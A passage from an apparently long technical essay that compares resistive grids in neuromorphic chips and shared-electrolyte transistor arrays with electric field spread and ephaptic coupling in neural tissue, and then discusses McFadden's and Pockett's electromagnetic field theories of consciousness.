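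Even on the ephaptic account, the voltage in the pocket acts only within a single cone's terminal, over about a micrometre. The signal spreads sideways across the retina earlier, through the gap junctions within the sheet of horizontal cells.

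## Where the grid resembles cortical field spread and where it does not

Horizontal cells have one voltage inside them and another in the fluid outside. The resistive grid models the inside voltage, whereas cortical fields spread through the fluid outside cells. Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's current law govern both, so the equations for the two look very similar.

| | Leaky resistive grid | Field spread in cortex |
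|---|---|---|
| Steady equation | ∇²V − V/L² = −V_in/L² | ∇²φ = −I_v/σ, for uniform σ |
| Dimensions | Two, with voltages only at nodes | Three, with a voltage at every point |
| Decay from one source | K₀(r/L), close to exponential far away | 1/r for a lone source, 1/r² for a dipole |
| Delay | About C/G, or 10 microseconds with the round values used earlier, and longer at a distance | None that matters for neural signals |
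| What sets the strength | R and G, which the designer chooses | Conductivity, and the size, timing and alignment of cells' currents |
| What is conserved | Current at each node, counting the leak | Current at each point, with no leak; each cell's membrane currents add up to zero |
| Where the shared voltage lies | Inside the modelled cells | Outside the cells |

The important difference in the equations is the term −V/L², which comes from the leak. At a node with no input of its own, some of the current arriving from elsewhere leaves the grid permanently. The fluid in cortex does not lose current this way, because when current enters a neighbouring cell, the same amount must come out elsewhere on that cell.

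A complete description of tissue needs both the voltage inside the cells and the voltage in the fluid around them. The simulation in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* has one equation for each, and requires the current leaving one region to enter the other at the membrane. If the outside voltage is constant everywhere, the fluid equation is no longer needed. For a thin sheet of passive, connected cells, the remaining equation is essentially the grid equation. The grid in a silicon retina therefore models neural tissue without the extracellular field, which is a problem if it is meant to replace that field.

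### How quickly the signal fades

The two equations could still give similar results over the distances that matter. For comparison, the voltage one node spacing from the source is 100% in each case. The dipole column assumes a sink and source much closer together than one node spacing.

| Distance (node spacings) | Point source in tissue | Dipole in tissue | Two-dimensional grid, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
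| 2 | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 24% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

Out to ten nodes, the grid's signal stays within about 35% of the point-source curve, and the two curves cross just before the seventh node. Someone who measured only this stretch, with a little noise, could mistake one for the other. At 50 nodes, the grid's signal is about 2,000 times smaller than the point source's. The grid matches a dipole less well near the source, where its signal fades more slowly than the dipole's. The grid and dipole curves cross at about 27 nodes, and by 50 nodes the grid's signal is 40 times smaller.

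Changing L doesn't fix this. An L of 20 gives the right 2% at 50 nodes but 30% instead of 10% at ten nodes. An L of 2.5 matches the dipole at ten nodes but is nearly a million times too weak at 50. In tissue, doubling the distance from a lone source halves the voltage at any starting distance. In the grid with L = 5, going from 5 nodes to 10 leaves 27% of the voltage, and going from 10 to 20 leaves 10%. A leaky grid can therefore match tissue locally but not at long range.

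The field's long range matters because there are far more cells at a distance than close by. Two per cent of one cell's voltage is negligible, but because the field decays slowly, the contributions of many distant cells can add up if the cells are active together and suitably aligned. This is how electrodes on the scalp can detect currents in the cortex. In a leaky grid, the exponential decay outweighs the increase in the number of sources with distance.

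### Making a grid behave more like tissue

The obvious first change is to remove the leak. Cserti, in *Application of the lattice Green's function for calculating the resistance*, works out what happens in an endless lattice of equal resistors when current enters at one node and leaves at another. On a square grid the resistance between neighbouring nodes is R/2, and between diagonal neighbours it is 2R/π. For nodes *n* spacings apart, with *n* large, it is close to

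(R/π)·(ln *n* + 1.617)

The grid's voltage falls logarithmically with distance from a single entry point, so each doubling of the distance lowers it by the same 0.11·IR. It never levels off, whereas tissue voltages approach zero. This is because current spreads over a circle in the grid and over a sphere in tissue, so it thins out more slowly in the grid.

Cserti also gives a more general integral that physicists use for electrons in crystals. It contains an adjustable number E, which is 2 for the leak-free grid. Comparing the integral with Kirchhoff's law shows that E = 2 + RG/2 for a leaky grid, or 2.02 when L = 5. This 1% increase changes the decay from logarithmic to nearly exponential.

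Stacking the grids and connecting each node to the ones above and below gives a cubic lattice. Cserti finds that the resistance in this lattice is R/3 between neighbours and never exceeds 0.505·R, however far apart the nodes are. If a current I enters at one node and leaves very far away, the voltage, calculated from these two resistances, is 0.253·IR at the entry node and 0.086·IR one node away. The formula for a continuous medium gives 0.080·IR at that distance. The lattice value is only 8% off, and it gets closer to the 1/r law farther out.

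Cserti's rule for the continuous limit also gives the resistor value, R = 1/(σa), where *a* is the distance in tissue that one node spacing represents. For tissue with a conductivity σ of 0.3 siemens per metre and a spacing of 50 micrometres, R is 67 kilohms. That is an ordinary value for a chip, since the transistors in Fernández-Berni and Carmona-Galán's blurring grid had a nominal resistance of 85 kilohms. At this spacing, a cubic millimetre of tissue would need 8,000 nodes and about 24,000 resistors.

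A flat vision chip could still hold a three-dimensional grid. Cserti points out that deforming a lattice leaves its resistances unchanged, because only the pattern of connections matters. A designer could therefore lay the twenty layers side by side and run wires between them, but this would lose much of the reduction in wiring that led Mahowald to choose a grid.

The third change is to have each silicon cell inject current at one node and remove the same amount at another, because real neurons don't inject current at a single point. In the cubic lattice, the voltage from such a pair falls as 1/r², as it does for a dipole in tissue. In a single leak-free sheet it falls as 1/r, like the voltage from a single source in three dimensions, so a flat grid can reproduce the 10% and 2% in the table. However, the voltage varies with direction in a way that a single source's does not. The pair produces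 no voltage along the perpendicular bisector of the line joining its nodes, while a single source produces the same voltage in every direction.

Removing the leak also affects timing. After a brief pulse at one node of a leak-free sheet, the voltage *n* nodes away peaks after about n²RC/4. With the 4-megohm resistors and 0.1-picofarad capacitances used earlier, this delay is a quarter of a millisecond at 50 nodes, which is long enough to matter when a spike lasts one millisecond. With 67-kilohm resistors, the delay is about 4 microseconds. A chip that imitates tissue over long distances therefore needs low resistances, and probably more power.

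### Earlier grids that stood for a continuous medium

Engineers used resistors to imitate a continuous medium long before the silicon retina. *Accuracy and Limitations of the Resistor Network* (Hechtel and Seeger, 1961) describes a network that solved Laplace's and Poisson's equations for the design of electron-beam devices. Poisson's equation is the tissue equation in the table above, and Laplace's is the same equation without sources. Hechtel and Seeger measured the network's error by how far a line of equal voltage lay from its correct position.

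Groundwater flow obeys the same kind of equation. The Kansas Geological Survey's review of ways to solve flow problems describes a resistor grid in which an operator adjusts the resistors one by one until the voltages match on-site measurements. It also describes the main alternative, a tank of conducting liquid whose depth varies to represent the layer of wet ground. For two-dimensional problems, a sheet of conducting paper is enough, according to an MIT text on electromagnetic fields.

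An electrolytic tank is closer to brain tissue than the grid is, because its conductor is continuous. *Electrolytic tank for studying the flow of liquids through tubes* (Denton and Lipson, 1961) approximates a current source spread evenly over the whole tank by feeding equal currents through conductors arranged in a square lattice. Only the sources in that tank are discrete, whereas a resistor network divides up the medium as well.

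Later engineers did the same on chips. Vittoz's *Pseudo-resistive networks and their applications to analog collective computation* (1997) lists "emulation of physical media" among the uses of transistor grids. In 2004, Vittoz again wrote about the subject and cited a model of the cochlea for this use. The cochlea is the fluid-filled spiral in the inner ear, where different pitches vibrate different parts of a membrane. In the model in Neely's *Mathematical Models of the Mechanics of the Cochlea* (1978), one stretch of membrane can affect another only through the fluid, which Neely treats as incompressible and free of viscosity. For small movements, the pressure in such a fluid obeys Laplace's equation, as voltage does in the parts of tissue that contain no sources.

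The cochlea chips are a better precedent for an artificial brain field than the silicon retina because their grids represent a medium outside the elements, and the elements both drive the medium and respond to it. *A Bidirectional Analog VLSI Cochlear Model* (Watts, Lyon and Mead, 1991) describes a chip with 545 stages that uses one subcircuit for the fluid and another for the membrane. Waves travelled along it as expected. In the two-dimensional design in *A subthreshold CMOS implementation of a two-dimensional mechanical cochlear model* (Om'mani and Furth, 1998), transistors acting as resistors represent the fluid, and each stage loads the stages before it. *Pseudo-voltage domain implementation of a 2-dimensional silicon cochlea* (Van Schaik and Fragniere, 2001) uses a grid of transistors for the mass of the fluid. The two later papers report simulations.

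However, a grid can solve the equation for a medium without having the same voltages as the medium. Van Schaik and Fragniere's grid is linear in the pseudo-voltage V* introduced earlier, so its actual voltages vary with the logarithm of the quantity it models. This doesn't affect predictions of how the cochlea responds to sound, but it would matter to anyone who wanted the chip to contain a copy of the original field.

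### Whether the shared voltage acts back on its sources

*Field closure, ice neurons, and when a dendrite is a motif* (Dehghani, 2026) presents a model of back-action in which a field acts on an element and the element's internal state changes the field in return, with gain γ. Melting channels in pond ice can look much like branching neurons, but their gain is zero because the temperature field shapes them and they have no internal state that could act on it. A neuron has a gain above zero, and Dehghani calls the completed loop "field closure".

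In Mead and Mahowald's first retina, the receptors drive the grid, but the grid has no effect on them. In Mahowald's feedback retina, the grid also acts back on the receptors, and in that respect it resembles ephaptic coupling.

The feedback loop is much stronger on the chip than in cortex. On Mahowald's test chip, a rise of one millivolt in the grid lowered a receptor's output by about six millivolts. In the 2011 experiments on rat cortex, each millivolt of change outside a cell changed the voltage across its membrane by about 0.6 millivolts. To complete the loop, that change must alter the cell's own currents enough to affect the field, and a single cell's effect on the field is tiny.

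The effects also differ in sign, because Mahowald's feedback always opposes the change that caused it, whereas an electric field can push a neuron either towards firing or away from it.

In simulations, the electric field of one cortical cell has little effect on another. When one of the two pyramidal cells in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* fires, the extracellular voltage reaches about −0.5 millivolts at its own membrane and −0.2 millivolts at its neighbour's, one micrometre away. This is not enough to make the neighbour fire, even though the simulation holds it close to threshold. The neighbour fires only when the conductivity of the extracellular fluid is 50 times lower than normal. For Purkinje cells the factor is 20. Healthy tissue is far more conductive than in either case.

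Small effects on spike timing can build up. Two simulated Purkinje cells that began firing about 5 milliseconds apart synchronized after some 8 seconds when the distance between them was one micrometre. At ten micrometres, they never fully synchronized and settled 1.8 milliseconds apart. With the conductivity cut to a tenth, the closer pair needed only about five spikes to synchronize. A version of the simulation without back-action did not reproduce this synchrony. The grid equations have no comparable build-up, because a passive grid simply settles.

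The contact between horizontal cells and cones is a much better match for the feedback retina. Vroman, Klaassen and Kamermans (2013), in *Ephaptic communication in the vertebrate retina*, call this kind of contact an ephapse and distinguish it from the diffuse local field potential. They argue that it suits the retina because it is fast and adds hardly any noise, since it uses no vesicles.

A resistor is a reasonable stand-in for the fluid here because the current has only one path. *Synaptic Transmission from Horizontal Cells to Cones Is Impaired* (2011) models the path out of the pocket in the cone's base as a single conductance. If we ignore the model's other channels and suppose that this path conducts 20 times as well as the hemichannels, the pocket sits at 1/21 of the horizontal cell's voltage. When the cell goes from −40 to −60 millivolts, the pocket goes from −1.9 to −2.9 millivolts.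 This change opposes the shared signal in the cone, as Mahowald's feedback does in a silicon receptor, but far more weakly.

The result depends heavily on the assumed conductances, which physiologists have disputed. Dmitriev and Mangel used a small resistive network to question whether the mechanism could work at all. *Hemichannel-Mediated and pH-Based Feedback from Horizontal Cells to Cones* answers them by extending the same network with more realistic channels and connections. *Horizontal Cell Feedback to Cone Photoreceptors in Mammalian Retina* (2020), a review that favours a chemical explanation, accepts the physics but considers the size of the voltage drop uncertain. According to *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina* (2015), anatomists have found hemichannels at the tips of horizontal cells in fish but not in mammals. Whichever account is right, we can infer little from these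 pockets about fields that spread through cortex.

### Whether the two do the same job

A resistive grid could serve the same function in a chip as electric fields do in a brain, even if its decay and feedback differ from theirs, but nobody has settled what that function is. For Mahowald, the fundamental difference between a chip and the biology it copies was that the chip is "explicitly designed to perform a particular function".

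The known ephaptic effects don't much resemble the grid's function. The grid computes an average, whereas the field is the sum of many cells' contributions. A thousand cells firing together in a suitable arrangement produce a larger field than a hundred do. But once an evenly lit patch is much wider than L, enlarging it hardly changes the grid's voltage at the patch's centre.

The balance between a unit's own input and its neighbours' also differs greatly. In a square grid with L = 5, a node's own input contributes about 2% of its voltage, and the rest comes from other nodes. In cortex, a natural field supplies only 1–2% of the voltage rise that a resting cell needs to fire, and the cell's own synapses must supply nearly all the rest.

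Unlike a neuron, a grid node also responds to a uniform change in voltage. If every receptor's voltage rises by one millivolt, every node's voltage does too, and the circuit uses the new level as its reference. A neuron responds only to voltage differences along its length, and a node has no length or direction. To imitate a neuron's response, a designer would have to connect each silicon neuron to two nodes and make it respond to the voltage difference between them. The silicon neuron could also put current into the grid at one of these nodes and draw it out at the other.

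The function of the brain's electric fields is unsettled. In *Cytoelectric coupling*, Pinotsis, Fridman and Miller (2023) propose that fields help to organize a neuron's internal scaffolding as well as its firing, but they also write that whether the fields are a mere by-product "is unknown".

The best-known attempt to disrupt the fields was in 1951, when Karl Lashley's group put strips of gold foil and metal pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, expecting the metal to short-circuit any important currents. The monkeys' vision did not suffer, and Lashley concluded that such currents were not an important factor in how the brain integrates its activity. Hunt and MacIver say that this result held the subject back for decades. They object that the relevant fields run all through the tissue, so metal in a few places would not remove them. Similarly, a wire joining a few nodes of a resistive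 grid forces those nodes to the same voltage and disturbs the ones close by, but leaves most of the grid unchanged. Lashley's experiment is therefore evidence against a theory in which vision depends on the exact shape of the field at those places, but it is much weaker evidence against weak effects on timing.

In Dehghani's model, field coupling makes activity last longer after a stimulus, which suggests one function that a chip could share. The model is a branching tree of 117 compartments, initially connected only along its branches, and its shape stays fixed when the coupling is turned on. Most of the added duration comes from a few "shortcuts" between compartments that lie close together in space but far apart along the branches. A resistive grid beneath a set of silicon neurons could provide such shortcuts because it connects them by position, regardless of their other wiring.

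Dehghani chose the model's gain rather than measuring it, so the model does not show that real dendrites work this way. At the amplitude of a spike, the field only slightly corrects the signal the branches already carry. The model's coupling also departs from the 1/r law for tissue. Coupling of 1/r made the simulated tree unstable at very small gains, so Dehghani multiplied it by an exponential decay. The result, exp(−r/λ)/r, is the law for a three-dimensional grid with a leak.

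## Devices whose elements share a real conducting medium or field

A resistive grid, even a three-dimensional one, imitates a conducting medium with separate components. Engineers have also built devices that share a real conducting medium, usually an electrolyte (salt water or a soft solid that contains mobile ions). A voltage applied at one place can affect every device in the medium, without a wire to each.

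### How ions switch a transistor

The usual device is the organic electrochemical transistor. Its channel, the path between source and drain, is a film of conducting plastic, most often a blend called PEDOT:PSS. Mobile positive charges on the PEDOT carry the current, and fixed negative charges on the PSS balance them. A positive voltage on the gate, an electrode in the electrolyte, drives positive ions into the film, where they take over balancing the fixed negative charges. The mobile charges then leave through the wires, and the film conducts less.

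In an ordinary transistor, the gate affects only a thin layer at the surface of the channel. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Bioelectronics* that in an organic electrochemical transistor, ions enter the whole thickness of the film, so a fraction of a volt has a large effect. Moving ions takes time, but *Transient Response and Ionic Dynamics in Organic Electrochemical Transistors* reports response times from just under a millisecond to less than a microsecond in recent designs.

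The gate voltage pushes all the ions in the bath a tiny distance at once, and those already beside the film enter it. The signal crosses the bath as an electric current, as in volume conduction. The ions that enter the film have not travelled from the gate, since a sodium ion needs two to three hours to diffuse five millimetres through water.

### Sixteen devices in one bath

Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras (2017), in *Neuromorphic device architectures with global connectivity through electrolyte gating*, put a 4 by 4 array of PEDOT:PSS channels under a single salt solution. Each channel was a square 50 micrometres wide, 5 millimetres from its nearest neighbours, with its own input and output wires. With the gate at zero volts, 100-millivolt pulses passed from every input to its output. As the gate voltage rose to 700 millivolts, all sixteen outputs fell to nearly zero. In deionized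 water, which contains few ions, the same voltage only partly suppressed them.

The position of the gate in the bath made almost no difference. The simplest model, a resistor for the electrolyte in series with a capacitor for the film, suggests why. The 100-millimolar solution conducts at about 1 siemens per metre, so in a deep bath the resistance between one channel and a distant gate is about 9 kilohms. Nearly all of this comes from the solution close to the channel, where the current is confined to a small area. Solution more than 5 millimetres away contributes less than half a per cent, so moving a distant gate changes the resistance very little.

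In the same model, if the film stores 40 farads per cubic centimetre, a typical value for PEDOT:PSS, each channel has a capacitance of 50 nanofarads and charges in roughly half a millisecond. After that, almost no current flows through the bath, so the voltage is nearly the same throughout it. Cortex never reaches this state because its cells keep driving current through the fluid around them.

Gkoupidenis and colleagues also tested whether the devices could affect one another. They disconnected the gate, applied a 50-millisecond pulse to the input of one channel, and measured the output of another. The output was about 5% of what that second channel produced when they pulsed its own input. It fell to about 2% with a hundredth of the salt and to zero in deionized water. The hundredfold dilution lengthens the charging time to roughly 50 milliseconds, about as long as the pulse, which would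 account for much of the drop.

They used this coupling to detect coincidences. Three channels received half-volt, 10-millisecond pulses, and a fourth, with no wire to any of them, gave its largest output when the three pulses arrived together. That output was slightly larger than the sum of its responses to each pulse alone.

### Oscillations through the electrolyte

The gate voltage can also vary over time. Gkoupidenis and colleagues applied a 600-millivolt sine wave with a period of 1,000 seconds, which smoothly opened and closed all the channels together. In a faster test, the gate voltage was high enough to keep a channel shut for most of each one-second cycle. Pulses arrived at the channel's input ten times a second but got through only when the gate voltage dipped to about 500 millivolts.

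Later, *Emulating homeoplasticity phenomena with organic electrochemical devices* found that a grid of devices under a common electrolyte behaved much like a single device, and that the electrolyte set the gain of all of them. Gkoupidenis, Malliaras and Themis Prodromakis then gave each device its own random input while a voltage oscillation ran through the electrolyte. According to Advanced Science News' *Brain connections* (2019), the outputs synchronized at a particular phase of the oscillation, although the inputs were unrelated. The researchers compared this with neurons that fire at a preferred phase of a brain rhythm.

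The channels probably conduct during only part of each cycle, so they can pass their random input only then. The 2017 array shows that a shared medium can impose common timing on unconnected elements, but it resembles cortex only loosely. A signal generator produced the array's oscillation, whereas the cells themselves produce the local field potential. The array also needed voltage swings of hundreds of millivolts, while a fraction of a millivolt shifted the spike timing of the rat neurons in the 2011 experiment.

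### Distance in a solid electrolyte

A gate's position matters much more if the electrolyte conducts poorly. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Spatial Ionic Dynamics in Solid-State Organic Electrochemical Transistors*, covered one transistor and five gates with a rubbery solid containing an ionic liquid. The gates were 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 millimetres from the channel. The nearest gate switched the transistor on at −0.45 volts, and the farthest at −0.78 volts.

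Distance mainly affected timing. In the material tested, increasing the distance between two electrodes from 2 to 20 millimetres raised the resistance about tenfold and left the capacitance unchanged, so a distant gate took much longer to charge the channel. Thirty milliseconds after the voltage came on, the nearest gate produced 83 times as much current as the farthest. After 100 seconds, the ratio was only 2.2. The transistor's response therefore depends on gate distance mainly before the medium settles, whereas a resistive grid with a leak keeps its spatial pattern for as long as the input lasts.

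The amount of ionic liquid determines how strongly a gate's effect depends on its distance, much as the ratio of two conductances determines the space constant of a grid. The ratio between the nearest and farthest gates was about 123 when ionic liquid made up 12.5% of the solid by weight, and 1.8 when it made up 50%. The more resistive material was also slower and showed more hysteresis, meaning that its response depended more on earlier voltages.

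Hou and colleagues used the effect to read 12 pressure sensors through a single transistor. Each sensor was connected to a gate at a different place, and the size and timing of the current indicated which sensor was pressed. A conventional circuit would need extra transistors to select the sensors one by one, but the geometry of the electrolyte makes these unnecessary. However, the signals travel only from the gates to the channel.

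### Shared electrolyte as a source of error

Much of the work published in 2026 aims to prevent devices from affecting each other through the electrolyte. In *Ion Compensation-Assisted Photolithography Enables High-Resolution Electrolytes for Neuromorphic Transistors*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a voltage on one transistor disturbed the current in its neighbour. They then divided the electrolyte into separate patches, using a light-sensitive material that can form features as small as 2 micrometres. This reduced the disturbance by 97.6% at 1.5 volts.

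Without the patches, switching the neighbour between 1.5 and −0.5 volts produced about six times as much noise power as signal power. A circuit that should have inverted one input behaved like a two-input NAND gate because voltage from a neighbour leaked in through the electrolyte. Such leakage is useful if the designer wants the second input. Gkoupidenis and colleagues had used the same kind of leakage to detect coincidences.

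*Organic Electrochemical Transistor Arrays with Integrated Lipid-Sealed Femtolitre Chambers* (2026) describes an array of 52 transistors, each built to be independent of the fluid around the others. The array is meant to detect the activity of membrane proteins, and a shared fluid would mix up the readings. Lee and colleagues describe a shared electrolyte as a way to compute with little wiring, but warn that ionic crosstalk will reduce accuracy as arrays become denser. They recommend patterned electrolytes, trenches and insulating walls to contain it. Digital designers insulate wires for much the same reasons, which make it unlikely that large commercial arrays will keep a fully shared bath unless someone finds a task that needs it.

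### Hales's neuromimetic chip

Colin Hales, a neuroscientist and engineer at the University of Melbourne, wants hardware designed around a shared electric field. Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, argue that the brain is essentially an electromagnetic field object, from atoms upwards. In a passage quoted in *Neuromorphic Chips*, a mailing-list discussion, Hales proposes chip materials whose fields are "structurally identical to those produced by neurons". Artificial neurons made from these materials would interact through their fields as well as through their other connections.

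*The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* describes a neuromimetic chip, a kind of inorganic brain tissue that would reproduce the physics of neural signalling directly. A neuromorphic chip, by contrast, runs a model of a neuron, even if that model is an analog circuit. At a large enough scale, the neuromimetic chip should produce electric and magnetic signals like those that EEG and MEG record outside the head.

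It remains a design. The article looks forward to the first prototype results "over the coming years", and in posts from December 2024 Hales wrote that no inorganic replica of this kind existed. In October 2025 he posted a picture of the field around a single pyramidal cell, but this was the output of a computation. (The computer in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, which Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey published in 2025, is also a proposal.)

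Hales argues mainly by analogy. A computer model of fire burns nothing, and a model of a stomach digests nothing, because the essential physics is missing. He sees no reason to assume that a model of a brain is an exception. But a computer that adds two numbers really does add them, so the analogy persuades only someone who already thinks that thought or experience is more like burning than like arithmetic. His point about method is stronger. Unless someone builds the physical replica and compares it with the model, nobody can find out whether the missing physics mattered.

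Such a chip would be hard to build, partly because its elements would be so small. A field of one volt per metre changes the voltage by only 10 microvolts over 10 micrometres. That change at the gate of a subthreshold transistor with n·U_T at 40 millivolts would alter the current by about 0.025%. The one-millimetre passive cable considered earlier shifts by 0.38 millivolts in the same field because it spans a hundred times the distance. For the field to influence the chip's elements, they would need to be about as long as neurons, or the field would need to be much stronger than the brain's. An EEG-like signal measured outside the chip would not show whether the field influenced anything inside it, just as ordinary EEG does not show this for the brain.

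### How these devices compare with a resistive grid

An electrolyte is continuous down to the scale of molecules, while a resistive grid has voltages only at its nodes. But the elements in contact with the electrolyte are as discrete as pixels. In Gkoupidenis and colleagues' array, 16 small squares of film sampled a bath many millimetres across, and no part of the circuit responded to the voltage elsewhere in the bath. The field in Hales's chip would also be continuous, as it is in any chip. His design would differ from others in how finely its elements responded to the field.

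In a resistive grid only the pattern of connections matters, whereas moving a gate in a solid electrolyte changes both the strength and the timing of its effect. That could interest theorists who want a system's physical shape to influence its rhythms. A well-conducting bath is a poor example of this because, by the resistance estimate above, two channels on opposite corners of the 2017 array, 21 millimetres apart, should affect each other almost as much as neighbours do. A resistive grid with a space constant of a few nodes has much stronger spatial structure, even though its medium is artificial.

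Each channel also responds to a uniform change in the bath's voltage, because wires hold the channel at a set voltage. In this respect it behaves like a grid node rather than a neuron.

The real medium does worse on back-action than might be expected. Each channel in the 2017 array both drove the bath and responded to it, but its response was a change in conductance. Voltage sources and a current meter fixed the voltages at the channel's two ends, so this change could hardly affect the bath. In the oscillation experiments, a generator also controlled the bath's voltage. Mahowald's feedback retina has the complete feedback loop that these arrays lack.

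The parts needed to complete the loop in an electrolyte already exist. Lee and colleagues describe organic transistors that produce spikes by themselves, including printed circuits whose firing rate depends on the surrounding ion concentration. An experimenter could put many of these in one bath with no generator and see whether they develop a common rhythm. Changing the bath's conductivity would alter the coupling without changing the wiring. It would also affect each device individually, so the experiment would need a control with each device in its own bath of the same solution.

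## Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness and the resistive grid

If several transistors in one bath fell into a common rhythm, the bath would be carrying influence in both directions, as the fluid in cortex does. That wouldn't settle whether anything there was conscious, even for someone who believes experience is part of the brain's electromagnetic field, because field theorists disagree about which fields are conscious. Johnjoe McFadden and the University of Auckland's Susan Pockett each set out a field theory in a book published in 2000. Both hold that experience is part of the brain's field, but they disagree about whether it has any effect.

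### McFadden's theory

*The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* (McFadden, 2002) describes a loop between neurons and the electromagnetic field they produce. When many neurons fire in synchrony, their fields add up at each point, and the combined field slightly changes the voltage across nearby membranes. In a neuron close to firing, this change can cause a spike by opening a few more voltage-sensitive channels, or it can prevent one. Information therefore passes from neurons into the field and back to other neurons. McFadden identifies consciousness with only the part of this information that reaches motor neurons, either directly or through memories that a person can later report.

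This restriction addresses the gap between the amount of information in the field and the amount in conscious thought. McFadden estimates that spikes in the cortex put about a trillion bits a second into the field, while conscious thought seems to handle about 40. He argues that most of the field's information never affects any neuron. A field changes the membrane voltage by a millivolt at most, and that voltage ranges over about 130 millivolts, so at any moment fewer than one neuron in a hundred should be close enough to its threshold to respond. This explains a reduction by a factor of about 100, but going from a trillion bits to 40 requires a factor of 25 billion. The requirement to reach motor neurons must therefore account for nearly all of the reduction, and McFadden doesn't estimate how much information it removes.

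On this theory, the field must carry information as well as be strong, and a strong, regular brain rhythm carries very little. The field also needs receivers. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* now proposes the ion channel HCN2 as one, partly because a related channel in fruit flies tunes how strongly taste neurons respond to each other's fields.

McFadden also thinks that all information has an inner aspect. In his view, a single particle is aware only of its own state. A field that encodes something complex has what he calls field awareness, but it can't communicate that awareness unless it can affect something. For him, consciousness is field awareness that can communicate. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, a 2023 review, describes this as a form of panpsychism, the view that some degree of mind is present throughout nature. McFadden can therefore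 readily grant that a chip has some awareness and still deny that it is conscious.

### Pockett's theory

Pockett (2017) argues in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* that all neural processing is unconscious and that a sensory experience is a three-dimensional pattern in the local field potential. She bases this on the timing and anatomy of cortical activity. Signals from the eye or ear reach the primary sensory cortex within about 20 milliseconds and spread forward. Experience seems to require a second wave of activity that returns to the same area 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, since magnetic pulses that disrupt the area then can abolish the experience. The first wave arrives mainly on star-shaped cells in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, and their fields cancel. The returning wave arrives in the top layer, on the aligned branches of pyramidal cells, and produces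 a large field. The large field therefore appears when and where experience does. These observations would also fit a theory that identified experience with the returning activity itself, so they don't favour the field over the neurons that produce it.

Pockett puts the minimum strength of a conscious field at about 50 microvolts squared per hertz, between 1 and 100 hertz. Strength alone isn't enough in her theory, because dreamless sleep produces enormous slow waves. The field must also have the right shape, which she proposed was a negative layer at the surface of the cortex and two positive layers below it, with a neutral region between them. Measurements in the auditory cortex of awake monkeys matched this only in part. The negative region reached deeper than she predicted, and the positive region lay only in the deepest layers.

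Unlike McFadden, Pockett doesn't think the field drives behaviour. The strength of a dipole's field falls with the cube of distance, so its patterns disappear within a few millimetres. They can act on the neurons that produced them, and must do so for anyone to report an experience, but they can't reach the distant neurons that start a movement. She therefore argues that people begin their actions unconsciously. McFadden calls a field that can't influence action a "ghost in the machine" and adds that natural selection could not have shaped it.

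*An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* (Barrett, 2014) proposes a field version of integrated information theory and raises a difficulty for both Pockett and McFadden. Suppose a slab of cortex generates a conscious field, and a surgeon cuts every nerve fibre that leaves it. If the brain communicates through fields, the person should still be able to report the experience, which is hard to believe. Pockett's 2017 account avoids this difficulty because any report has to travel along ordinary nerve fibres. The difficulty is more serious for McFadden, who needs the field to influence the neurons that initiate actions.

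Pockett has proposed a direct test in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains. A computer would inject just enough current into the auditory cortex to cancel the field potential that a click normally evokes. If the injected current was an exact inverse of the usual potential, the synapses must have worked normally. If the patient then failed to hear the click, that would be good evidence for the theory. As with Durand's clamp in hippocampal slices, though, the injected current would also act on the cells. By 2017 she had repeatedly tried and failed to find somewhere to run the experiment.

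### The argument from unity

The main attraction of field theories is that they might explain why experience seems unified. Someone who looks at a drawing sees one figure, although thousands of separate neurons handle its lines and angles. McFadden asks readers to imagine people in place of the neurons, passing signals by shaking hands. The drawing shows an impossible triangle, whose corners can't fit together in three dimensions. Together the people work out that the triangle is impossible, and the last person announces it, but none of them has seen a triangle. McFadden thinks that real neurons are in the same position, and that only the brain's electromagnetic field contains the whole figure.

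McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, restates the point as a difference between integration in time and integration in space. The output of a computer's last logic gate depends on many inputs, but they passed through different gates at different times, and no physical object ever held them all together. He argues that only a field integrates information in space. His examples in *Carving Nature at Its Joints* are a person's weight and the direction of a compass needle, which reflect the mass and magnetism of the entire planet.

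Those examples don't give his argument enough support. Weight is a single number, and a planet with its mass arranged differently could produce the same number. Similarly, six numbers completely describe the electromagnetic field at any one point, three for its electric part and three for its magnetic part. They combine the effects of all the sources without recording what each contributed. The detail survives only across many points in the field, just as it is spread over many neurons, so no single point could account for seeing a triangle either.

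McFadden could reply that the whole field sees it. But he calls it "preposterous" to say the same of a whole network, so he has to explain why a field is different. He says that a field has no extent in space or time in its own frame of reference. This seems to be based on a fact about light that doesn't apply well here. Light has no frame of reference in which it is at rest, and the slow fields around neurons don't travel like light anyway, but stay with the currents that produce them.

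The remaining claim is that a field is physically one thing, but this implies nothing about experience even if it is true. Two unrelated drawings on one sheet of paper don't make one picture. The brain's field is also no less continuous in dreamless sleep, when there is no experience to unify.

An electromagnetic field is continuous and doesn't stop at the skull, so if one field meant one experience, two people in a room should share an experience. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, ask why a unified experience has hard limits and why those limits fall at the scale they do. McFadden's answer is that the conscious field includes whatever networks contribute to it above the level of background noise.

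Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, describe two problems with this answer. A change in the surroundings could switch a system's consciousness on or off while the system stayed the same. Noise also varies over time and from place to place, so parts of a supposedly unified field would repeatedly leave and rejoin it. A theorist could avoid both problems by fixing an absolute threshold, but would then have to justify choosing that strength over a slightly lower one.

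They would rather look for boundaries in the field's topology, the features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a region is closed off from the rest. That question has a yes-or-no answer even when the field is noisy. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats this idea as a separate objection to conscious digital computers. The idea solves the problem of edges in principle, but someone has to find such regions in a living brain and show that they match what the person experiences.

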